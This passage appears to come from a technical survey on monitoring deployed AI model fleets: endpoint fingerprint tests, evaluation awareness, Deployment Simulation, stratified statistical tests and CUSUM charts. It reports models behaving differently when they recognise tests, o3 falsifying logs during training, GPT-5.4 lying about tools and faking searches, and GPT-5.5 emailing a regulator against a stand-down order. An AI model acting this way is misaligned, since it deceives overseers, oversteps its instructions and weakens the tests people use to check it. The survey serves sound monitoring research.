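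In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues compared providers of the open model Kimi-K2. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every new fingerprint triggered an alarm. DeepInfra may have been changing its servers constantly, or running several kinds of server and dividing requests among them differently each time. These explanations would call for different repairs, but fingerprints of the endpoint cannot distinguish them.

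### Counting telltale answers

A tester can detect smaller shares by examining answers one at a time instead of averaging them. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask an endpoint for random numbers or strings, which each model produces with its own biases. They then count *tells*, answers that would be unusual for the expected model.

Suppose altered servers produce a telltale output half the time and healthy ones never do. If a fraction p = 0.8% of requests reach altered servers, about 400 requests give an 80% chance of seeing at least one such output. The number of requests needed grows as 1/p, which is much slower growth than 1/p² as p gets small.

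But healthy models also give some answers that look like tells. If 1% of their answers do, the tester must distinguish a rate of 1.39% from 1%, which takes about 4,500 requests for the same power. At still smaller shares, the number of requests again grows roughly with 1/p². The method therefore works best when tells are very rare in healthy answers.

Zhang and colleagues report an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7% when a substitute model answered 30% of requests. These figures cover only pairs of models whose identifying traits differed enough for the method to work.

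*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, applies the idea to ordinary answers. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It then corrects for anything that shifts the whole batch, such as a different temperature, and counts the answers that remain extreme. The calculation requires the advertised model's weights. An operator has these, but an outside tester has them only for open models.

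The preprint tested 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions, with 200 requests each. When the substitute answered 10% of requests, the median power was 0.99. The method had no power in one combination, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. When the substitute answered 5% of requests, power ranged from 0 to 0.96. Anthropic's misrouting initially affected about a sixth of that share.

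### Which faults these tests detect

Endpoint tests work well for detecting changes that affect most requests and last for days, such as new weights or coarser quantization on every server. Where log probabilities are available, a tester can detect a very small change of this kind for a few cents a year. A sentinel is also adequate for detecting these changes, which are shared across the fleet.

The tests are much weaker against local faults. At the start of the August 2025 misrouting, Model Equality Testing would have needed millions of answers. At the 16% peak, it would still have needed about 9,800, all collected within an hour. One defective chip in a large fleet affects an even smaller share of requests.

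A test that compares each day with the previous one can also miss a gradual rollout. If an operator replaces a twentieth of its servers each day, consecutive days differ by only a twentieth of the full change. Stability Monitor keeps the same baseline until it raises an alarm, so the difference can grow large enough to detect.

The probes in all these studies are also short and start a new conversation, so they would miss the same faults as a fresh-session sentinel, including the Claude Code reasoning bug.

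### Changes that do no harm

A sensitive test detects many changes that users would never notice. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers that offered the same model, their method flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in quantization and in the programs that run on the chips. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. One of the 37 changes found by log-probability tracking was probably superficial, because the tokens' labels changed but their probabilities did not.

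The test could also raise an alarm when an endpoint has only become more consistent. Answers to border inputs often depend on small numerical differences between requests. If an operator installed batch-invariant kernels, those differences would disappear, each prompt would probably get the same answer every time, and the test would report a change.

The size of a change doesn't reliably show how harmful it is either. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD with differences in accuracy on a programming test and found that it accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints had a large MMD but similar accuracy because both gave mostly wrong answers, but different ones.

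One remedy is to decide beforehand which variations are acceptable. Gao and colleagues accepted two levels of precision. *API-TAIL* accepts 16 to 19 configurations, including different temperatures, default system prompts and settings that discourage repetition. The repetition settings had to be included because one model's developer used them on its own endpoint, which would otherwise have failed the audit.

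A longer list of acceptable configurations makes real faults easier to miss. In the preprint, a version of Model Equality Testing recalibrated to accept the same configurations had zero power against 10% substitution with 200 requests. The company was comparing a rival method with its own, but the result is unsurprising because 10% substitution reduces MMD² to a hundredth of its value under full substitution, which is easily smaller than the differences between acceptable configurations.

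### Harm outside the probes

An endpoint can also pass one set of probes and fail another. In the 2024 audit, Amazon's Llama-3 8B endpoint passed on Wikipedia and programming prompts but failed on general instructions. Groq's Llama-3.1 8B endpoint failed only on programming, so a tester who used only Wikipedia prompts would have missed both failures.

Narrow probes may be enough, because training usually changes weights throughout a model. Gao and colleagues gave a Llama model a little extra training on computer code and could detect the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. On TinyChange, the single letter "x" worked nearly as well as longer prompts.

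This reasoning applies to changes in the weights, but not to a provider that chooses a model by the type of question, because the probes may always reach the same model. It also fails for a setting that shortens long answers without affecting the first token. A provider that recognised the probes could answer them from a stored copy while changing the model for everyone else.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking as a cheap first alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. That investigation has to measure the behaviour that matters to users, such as accuracy, refusals or flattery. Any of these endpoint tests would probably have detected the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but OpenAI already knew it had changed the model.

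## Whether a tested or simulated copy behaves like those in use

A sentinel can run the same weights and hardware as the fleet and still misrepresent how the fleet behaves, because its inputs are tests. Users send other kinds of requests, and the model may recognise a test and respond to it differently.

A sentinel can fail at a different rate from the fleet simply because it receives different inputs. Suppose every instance fails 1% of short questions and 10% of long jobs that use tools. If 30% of the fleet's requests are long jobs and the rest are short questions, the fleet fails 3.7% of the time. A sentinel that receives only short questions fails 1% of the time, and sending it more of them makes that estimate more precise but no closer to 3.7%. An operator who knows the mix of real requests can send the sentinel the same mix. It is harder to prevent the system from recognizing a test,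 because any feature that distinguishes a probe from a real request can reveal it.

### How well models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that an exchange is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The suite has 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

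Those models were asked directly whether they were in a test, and they may not consider the possibility unasked. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated research jobs with opportunities to sabotage AI safety work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

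A model can suspect that it is being tested because of the task or because of the software it runs in. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues took ordinary coding tasks that staff at the UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Code and ran them again in their test software. When models were asked which of two transcripts was the test, the best one was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. Models still found the sabotage scenarios, which ran in the same software, more test-like than real use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also attributes awareness to the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the scenario. A sentinel's ordinary questions may therefore be mistaken for a user's, but tests for serious misbehaviour are the hardest to disguise.

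If an operator finds no remarks about testing in a sentinel's answers, that is little evidence that the sentinel didn't detect a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In every model, the probe distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the internal signal and stated awareness stayed below 0.19.

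Training can also remove a model's remarks about grading or oversight. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a test in which its o3 model could falsify a log. Late in one stage of training, the model reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released version, the rates were 2.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

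### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Several experiments found that a model's behaviour can change depending on whether it thinks it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its stated awareness of being tested, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave when tempted. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that test awareness had significant effects on safety behaviour, which differed between models. *Value Leakage* (2026) used a simpler method, a note at the start of each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The note nearly eliminated a bias in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed it in Gemini 3.1 Pro. These changes suggest that the models had not treated the original prompts as tests, since the note should have had no effect if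 they had.

Other studies found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between observed and unobserved settings. It cites another in which stated awareness had limited influence on behaviour.

These results are compatible because telling a model about a test, altering its internal activity and waiting for it to mention a test are different methods. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. An operator cannot assume that a result for one model holds for another.

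If recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, a sentinel can be nearly useless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it treats 5% of real conversations and 99% of probes as tests, the fleet misbehaves in 1.9% of real conversations and the sentinel in 0.02% of probes. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 15,000 probes, or about 160 real conversations, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

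Making a test more realistic can change what it measures. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the users and tools that the tested model deals with. They asked the tested model to choose the more realistic of two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. Four models picked the audit between 1% and 14% of the time; 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. After the researchers had the auditor revise each of its steps for realism, the models picked the audit between 6% and 26% of the time.

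The revised, more realistic audits produced more worrying behaviour in three models and less in GPT-5.5. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 had mostly taken drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator after a blunt order to stand down. The revised audits never created that situation. Sonnet 4.6 had refused to go along with harm when it was obvious, but did so when the harm was part of routine work. The cruder original audits had overstated GPT-5.5's problems and understated Sonnet 4.6's, and the change in scenarios explains much of this without assuming that the models knew they were being tested.

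### Deployment Simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that starts from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it *Deployment Simulation*. It works as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic to the current model, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
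2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade each reply for the known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the candidate after release.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates.

If someone has asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a lease, for example, the simulation keeps the three questions and GPT-5.2's first two answers. GPT-5.4 then writes the third answer.

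The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them came from GPT-5.4. For that model, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. They compared these forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One, called Challenging Prompts, tests the candidate model on real prompts that caused trouble before. The other assumes that the previous model's rates will continue.

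The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before they had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). These cases cover only disallowed content, pooled over three releases. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts had produced no failures from any model and so gave no direction. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation was right in nine of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven of ten, a difference too small to mean much. Some of the changes in the real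 rate may also have been due to chance. Extremist content fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which is a drop from about four replies to two in samples of roughly 200,000.

The simulation also forecast the size of each rate. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

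| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stated evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall to less than a sixth of its former level, but it tripled.

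The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict better overall than the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts, averaged over the categories. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, which does not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine, because an old rate is hard to improve on when little has changed. The average depends heavily on common behaviours, and leaving out fabricated facts alone would have given the simulation the better average.

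The simulation did beat Challenging Prompts on the same score (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes. With the original forecasts, made before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

There is less evidence that the search for new misbehaviour works. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later search of simulated replies showed that the method would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, a search of real traffic found no new kinds of misbehaviour. This result rules out new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000 if the search detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, but that assumption is based on a single, fairly common example.

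### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the new model's users bring different conversations, or because the simulation differs from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an additional run in which GPT-5.4 rewrote replies in its own conversations. Let A be the forecast rate, from GPT-5.4 continuing GPT-5.2's conversations. Let B be the rate when GPT-5.4 continues its own conversations in the simulation, and C the rate in real use. Then

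A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

The ratio A/B measures the effect of different conversations, since the model and the simulation stay the same. The ratio B/C measures the effect of the simulated environment, since the model and the conversations stay the same. The two effects can cancel, making the forecast correct by accident, as when changed conversations double a rate and the environment halves it.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight of that error. The researchers generated replies with different software from the live service's. They suspect this mismatch was the main source of the environment error and have since fixed it.

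The ratio B/C is the most direct published test of whether a simulated copy behaves like those in use. The simulation used the same weights and questions from real users, but one behaviour was many times rarer in it than in actual use. A sentinel can differ from its fleet in the same way if the operator copies the model and the inputs but not the surrounding software.

A deployment may also have no single rate to forecast. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than between deployments, although OpenAI also changed system prompts during those weeks. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, but now think the most recent traffic would have been a better guide.

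### Whose conversations the study left out

The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, conversations with attached files, and anything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API or Codex. It covered only the reasoning versions of the models.

The excluded requests could not be sampled, so the forecasts apply only to the rest. Suppose the study covers 60% of a fleet's requests, which produce 10 bad replies per 100,000, while the other 40% produce 60 per 100,000. The fleet's overall rate is then 30 per 100,000, three times what the study would measure, and a larger sample of the covered requests would not reveal the difference. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates best represent the traffic that remained after filtering.

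The excluded groups probably differ in ways that matter. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, businesses upload documents, and coding agents act on files. People may also use temporary chats for subjects they don't want on record. The Claude Code faults of 2026 never affected developers who called the models directly, which shows that one group can have a problem that another lacks.

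### Awareness in simulated and real conversations

Conversation openings taken from real use should contain few signs of a test. As a check, GPT-5.2 classified its own conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests. For traditional evaluations, the share was between 98.9% and 100%, largely because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

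They also counted *metagaming*, which is reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task. It appeared in 0.076% of simulated conversations and 0.12% of real ones, compared with 62% and 76% in two groups of alignment tests. These rates can change quickly with training, so each new model needs its own measurement. According to OpenAI, explicit awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stage of o3's training.

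Similar rates of awareness don't prove similar behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast of stated awareness was close, at 2.7 cases per 100,000 against 2.2, but its forecast of calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. Similar awareness makes one cause of different behaviour less likely but doesn't rule out the others.

Equal rates also don't show that a model can't distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. A model might label both kinds as real use when shown them separately, yet pick out the simulated one when shown them side by side. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a candidate before release continues those of its predecessor. Li and colleagues tested an earlier version of this method by regenerating up to the last nine messages of a conversation, and found that which model had written the original still affected how test-like the conversation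 appeared. This effect may not change what a candidate does, but the awareness figures for GPT-5.2 can't rule out that it does.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and earlier commands, which a text record only partly preserves. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore had a second model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses.

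The simulator could look up what the tools returned in the original session, so that an identical command got an identical result. It could also run commands on a copy of the code as it stood at the time, use a database of past tool responses from other sessions, and read from network services without changing them.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the opening of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to identify the real one. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, nearly the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 regenerated steps in its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use.

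This is strong evidence that the simulated tools looked right to that judge, but a more capable judge might notice differences. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code, and staff may use a coding agent differently from customers. The original session's record also helps less when the new model takes different steps, which is likely when its behaviour has changed most.

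### A version for outside auditors

Outsiders cannot sample OpenAI's private traffic, so the researchers repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had agreed to publication. Three models each wrote the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. When comparing two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, slightly better than chance.

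An outsider usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which some graders need to judge whether the model meant to deceive. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

The public data are much weaker for agents. Errors for the six categories that relate mainly to tools and long tasks were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll also ran OpenAI's models with the same safety systems as the live service. An auditor who calls a model through an API may not have those systems, and the results would then include an environment error of unknown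 size.

The public version does allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models' answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Ordinary conversations may therefore provide some evidence about serious misbehaviour, though Sheahan and Carroll suggest more cautiously that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common failings such as invented facts. The ranking is also weak evidence of how often any one model misbehaves, because forecasts based on WildChat have been checked only against OpenAI's own traffic.

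### More than one reply

Deployment Simulation tests one reply at a time. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts for ChatGPT. But each simulated reply follows a history that another model wrote, so the new model's own habits cannot build up. If the new model flatters a little more with each answer, the simulation measures only the first increase. It also misses the long-session effects described earlier, except where the original conversation contained them, and it cannot reproduce contact with other agents.

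*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) goes further by having models continue real agent sessions. To check realism, a judge compares both the continuation and its source session with other real sessions. Some real sessions already look artificial, so judging the source as well shows whether the continuation looks worse. Some of the comparison sessions contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone does not mark a transcript as a test. This check covers only how realistic the transcripts look. To check the behaviour itself, an operator would have to compare how often it occurs in the continuations and in real sessions, as OpenAI did for single replies.

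Simulations are still unlikely to include rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires about 30 million, by the rule of three. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. That would not help with a failure that depends on a new tool or ability, because none of the old conversations would have given the model a reason to use it.

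## Monitoring designs that cover the whole fleet

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated whether its running fleet had a fault. Since the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September, more and more users had complained publicly that Codex, the company's coding assistant, was getting worse. OpenAI saw no sign of this in its main product metrics or its own staff's use, but it assigned a team to the question full time.

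### The Codex investigation of October 2025

The team first upgraded the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a complaint to the cluster (group of servers) and the exact hardware that had produced the answer. It also publicised the command to get enough reports to notice an excess from any one cluster or type of hardware. According to Tibo, engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

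An excess of complaints from one type of hardware is visible only when compared with that type's share of traffic, as with complaints about a canary. Twelve of the next 100 complaints would be suspicious if they came from hardware that serves 5% of sessions, but normal if they came from hardware that serves 12%.

OpenAI then simplified the system by removing more than 60 *feature flags* and starting to remove another 80. Feature flags are switches that turn a piece of software on for some requests and off for others, which lets engineers introduce changes safely. Sixty independent switches allow 2⁶⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion. Most would never occur, but an operator could not treat every combination as a separate stratum. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup that customers used.

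Finally, the team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and trained models to find which factors predicted whether users kept using Codex from hour to hour. The factors tested included the cluster, the hardware, the Codex build, the operating system, the time of day and the user's plan. The usage data can mislead, because hardware that mainly serves people late in the evening may appear to drive them away. Including the time of day in the model reduces this problem. Evaluations avoid it because every type of hardware gets the same questions.

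The evaluations showed slightly worse performance on some older hardware, and the retention analysis partly supported this. OpenAI removed that hardware from the fleet but didn't publish the size of the difference or the hardware's share of traffic, so outsiders can't tell how many complaints the hardware explains.

The team also found a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that limits which tokens the model may choose so that its output has a required structure. The bug made the model produce unusual sequences of tokens and sometimes change language in the middle of a sentence, as when an English explanation of some code ended in Korean. OpenAI believes that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. At that rate, an operator would have to examine about 1,200 random sessions to have a 95% chance of finding an affected one. A user who gets such an answer notices it at once.

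The team also found that after a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted a file and created it again, which could cause trouble if something interrupted it halfway. Repeated compaction also reduced performance. The team ruled out several other explanations by testing every Codex version from 0.40 onwards, two months of prompt changes and the effect of web search. It reviewed more than 100 code changes to the API and found that one had added two newline characters to each tool description, but concluded that they made no difference.

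OpenAI found no single large cause and attributed the complaints to a combination of changing behaviour and smaller faults. It did not establish how much each contributed or whether Codex had become worse for the average user. Evaluations on each type of hardware in October could show which types were worse then, but the team would have needed earlier results for the same types to find out when a difference arose. OpenAI has since set up a permanent team to study how Codex performs in real use.

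### What each design can find

The investigation combined several ways of watching a fleet, which differ in what they can detect and what they cost.

| Design | Finds | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed sentinel | Changes common to all instances | Faults on other hardware, builds or regions | One set of probes |
| One sentinel per stratum | Faults shared by a whole stratum | Faults on other instances in the stratum | One set of probes per stratum |
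| Probes to random instances | Faults on any type of instance, if common enough | Rare faults, and those that need real sessions | Many probes, and control over routing |
| Samples of real traffic | Faults that depend on users' inputs or long sessions | Faults in conversations the operator may not read | Grading and privacy protection |
| User reports | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Faults that users don't notice, or like | Staff time to sort and trace reports |

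The probes in the first three designs can be any of the endpoint tests described earlier or graded questions like those in the evaluations Anthropic now runs continuously on its production systems.

A rotating sentinel moves to a different instance each day. Because the operator isn't comparing the same instance from one day to the next, differences between instances add noise. But rotation eventually covers the whole fleet. In a fleet of 1,000 instances, an operator who tests 20 different ones each day reaches them all in 50 days. Rotation is therefore suited to finding lasting faults, such as defective chips. If a fault affects one instance for only three days, the operator has a 6% chance of testing that instance in time. An operator could keep a fixed sentinel in each stratum to detect change and rotate other probes through the remaining instances to find local faults.

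Real traffic is the only source in the table that automatically includes users' settings, files and long histories, but operators cannot freely read it. Privacy controls slowed Anthropic's search for faults in 2025, and OpenAI's Deployment Simulation covered only users who had agreed to the use of their data.

Probes contain no user's private text, so an operator can send them to every stratum, including those serving customers whose conversations it may not read. Software can also count error messages, repeated requests or unexpected characters on each type of hardware without showing the conversations to staff. These counts would reveal an answer that switches to Korean, but not a fluent but wrong answer. To find fluent errors, the operator needs conversations it has permission to examine, and user reports can supply some of them.

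### Twelve strata and two tests

Once an operator has results from each stratum, it can test the strata separately or combine them. Suppose a fleet has 12 strata with equal traffic, and each passes 80% of the operator's probes. The operator sends 200 independent probes to each stratum before a certain date and another 200 afterwards. For a single stratum or for the whole fleet, it calculates

z = (pass rate before − pass rate after) / (standard error of the difference).

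If nothing has changed, z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The next table gives the expected values of z for two kinds of fault.

| Change | z in an affected stratum | z for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One stratum falls from 80% to 60% | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| All 12 strata fall from 80% to 76% | 1.0 | 3.35 |

When one stratum falls by 20 points, the fleet's average falls by only 1.7 points, which chance could easily explain. When every stratum falls by 4 points, the fall is about as large as each stratum's standard error of 4.1 points, but it becomes clear when the strata are combined, because the standard error drops to 1.2 points. An operator who tests only the individual strata or only the fleet's average will probably miss one of these faults.

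If each of the 12 strata is tested with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy fleet would trigger at least one alarm 46% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests, as in the earlier example with 125 pools. Each stratum then gets about 0.42%, which raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 2.9. With the fault in one stratum, that stratum's z still exceeds this threshold about 94% of the time.

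If the operator counts the whole-fleet test as a thirteenth test, the threshold stays at about 2.9, but the chance of detecting the common shift is only about 68%. A better approach divides the 5% limit on the overall false-alarm rate, giving 2.5% to the whole-fleet test and splitting the other 2.5% among the strata. The thresholds are then 2.24 for the fleet and 3.08 for each stratum, and the operator detects the common shift about 87% of the time and the local fault about 92% of the time.

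These figures depend on the probes being independent. Suppose the operator sends all 200 probes for a stratum to one randomly chosen server and picks a different server the second time. If the correlation between answers from the same server is 0.05, each set of 200 is equivalent to only about 18 independent probes, and the expected z for the local fault falls from 4.5 to about 1.4.

Some faults affect several strata but not the whole fleet. If three strata share a type of chip and all drop from 80% to 70%, the expected z is about 2.3 in each of them and 2.1 for the fleet. With a threshold of 3.08 for each stratum and 2.24 for the fleet, these tests together will miss the fault about a third of the time. A single test of the three strata combined has an expected z of 4.0, and an operator who suspects that the chip type matters can plan it in advance. Testing every possible group would be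 less effective, because 12 strata form 4,095 groups, which would raise the Bonferroni threshold to about 4.4.

### One monitor for each hospital

*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how separate monitors compare with a central one. The researchers studied a model that uses MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast cancer. They divided the model's predictions for 300 patients among four simulated hospitals, inserted artificial drift at random points and gave each hospital its own monitor.

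Each monitor compared new batches of predictions with a reference set, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and flagged a batch if the p-value was below 0.05. It did not need to know whether the predictions were correct. The researchers also defined an agreement score,

S = (number of monitors that flag drift) / (number of monitors).

If three of the four hospitals flag drift in the same period, S is 0.75. A high score suggests a common shift, while a score of 0.25 means only one hospital has flagged drift.

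The researchers compared the hospital monitors with one central monitor that pooled all the predictions. The next table shows each design's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct), its sensitivity (the share of drifting batches it flagged) and its F1 score, which combines the two.

| Design | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central monitor | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
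| Hospital monitors, one shared reference | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Hospital monitors, first production batch as reference | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Hospital monitors, adaptive reference | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Hospital monitors, own references | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The central monitor missed 45% of the drifting batches. Hospital monitors with their own references missed only 14%, but a quarter of their alarms were false, compared with 9% for the central monitor. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a real change than to investigate a false alarm. The F1 scores also varied considerably between simulations, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the central monitor and 0.19 for these hospital monitors, while the gap between the two averages was 0.10.

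Some of the false alarms probably came from small samples, since two of the hospitals had reference samples of only 11 and 14 patients. Each monitor's threshold of 0.05 also gives four hospitals without drift about a 19% chance of at least one false flag per batch, if the tests are independent. Rafael-Palou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the simulated drift made predictions less accurate.

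The agreement score can miss a small common shift because it counts flags without measuring how strong the evidence is. If all 12 strata in the earlier example fell from 80% to 76%, about two of them would exceed the uncorrected threshold of 1.96, compared with 0.6 in a healthy fleet. The score would be only about 0.16, although the combined test would give a z of 3.35. The score has a privacy advantage, since each hospital can keep its patients' data and send only a yes or no.

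### CUSUM charts for slow drift

Comparing a model's results on two dates is a poor way to detect slow drift, and repeating the comparison every day produces more false alarms. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should monitor deployed models the way statisticians monitor industrial processes. The operator chooses a score, such as the refusal rate or the share of correct answers, estimates its normal behaviour and applies a rule that signals a lasting change.

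A standard rule is the *CUSUM chart*, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up small deviations that would each look like chance. Let y be today's shortfall, which is the baseline pass rate minus today's pass rate, divided by the standard deviation of daily results. The chart updates a running total C:

C today = max(0, C yesterday + y − k).

The operator raises an alarm when the running total C exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k each day keeps ordinary variation from accumulating in C. Operators usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, measured in standard deviations. C never falls below zero, so a run of good days cannot offset a later decline. A second total with the sign of y reversed detects increases.

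Suppose an operator sends 200 probes a day to a stratum with a baseline pass rate of 80%, so the standard deviation of the daily results is about 2.8 points. With k at 0.5, a result of 79% leaves the running total at zero. Results of 76.5%, 77% and 76% on the next three days raise it to 0.7, 1.3 and 2.2. None of these results is remarkable alone, but if the pass rate stays this low, the total will soon pass a limit of 5.

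A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but delays real ones. The next table gives figures published by SAS, a statistics software company, for charts that detect both increases and decreases. The figures are for a k of 0.5 and one result per day.

| Limit h | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 465 | 10.4 |
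| 6 | 1,277 | 12.4 |

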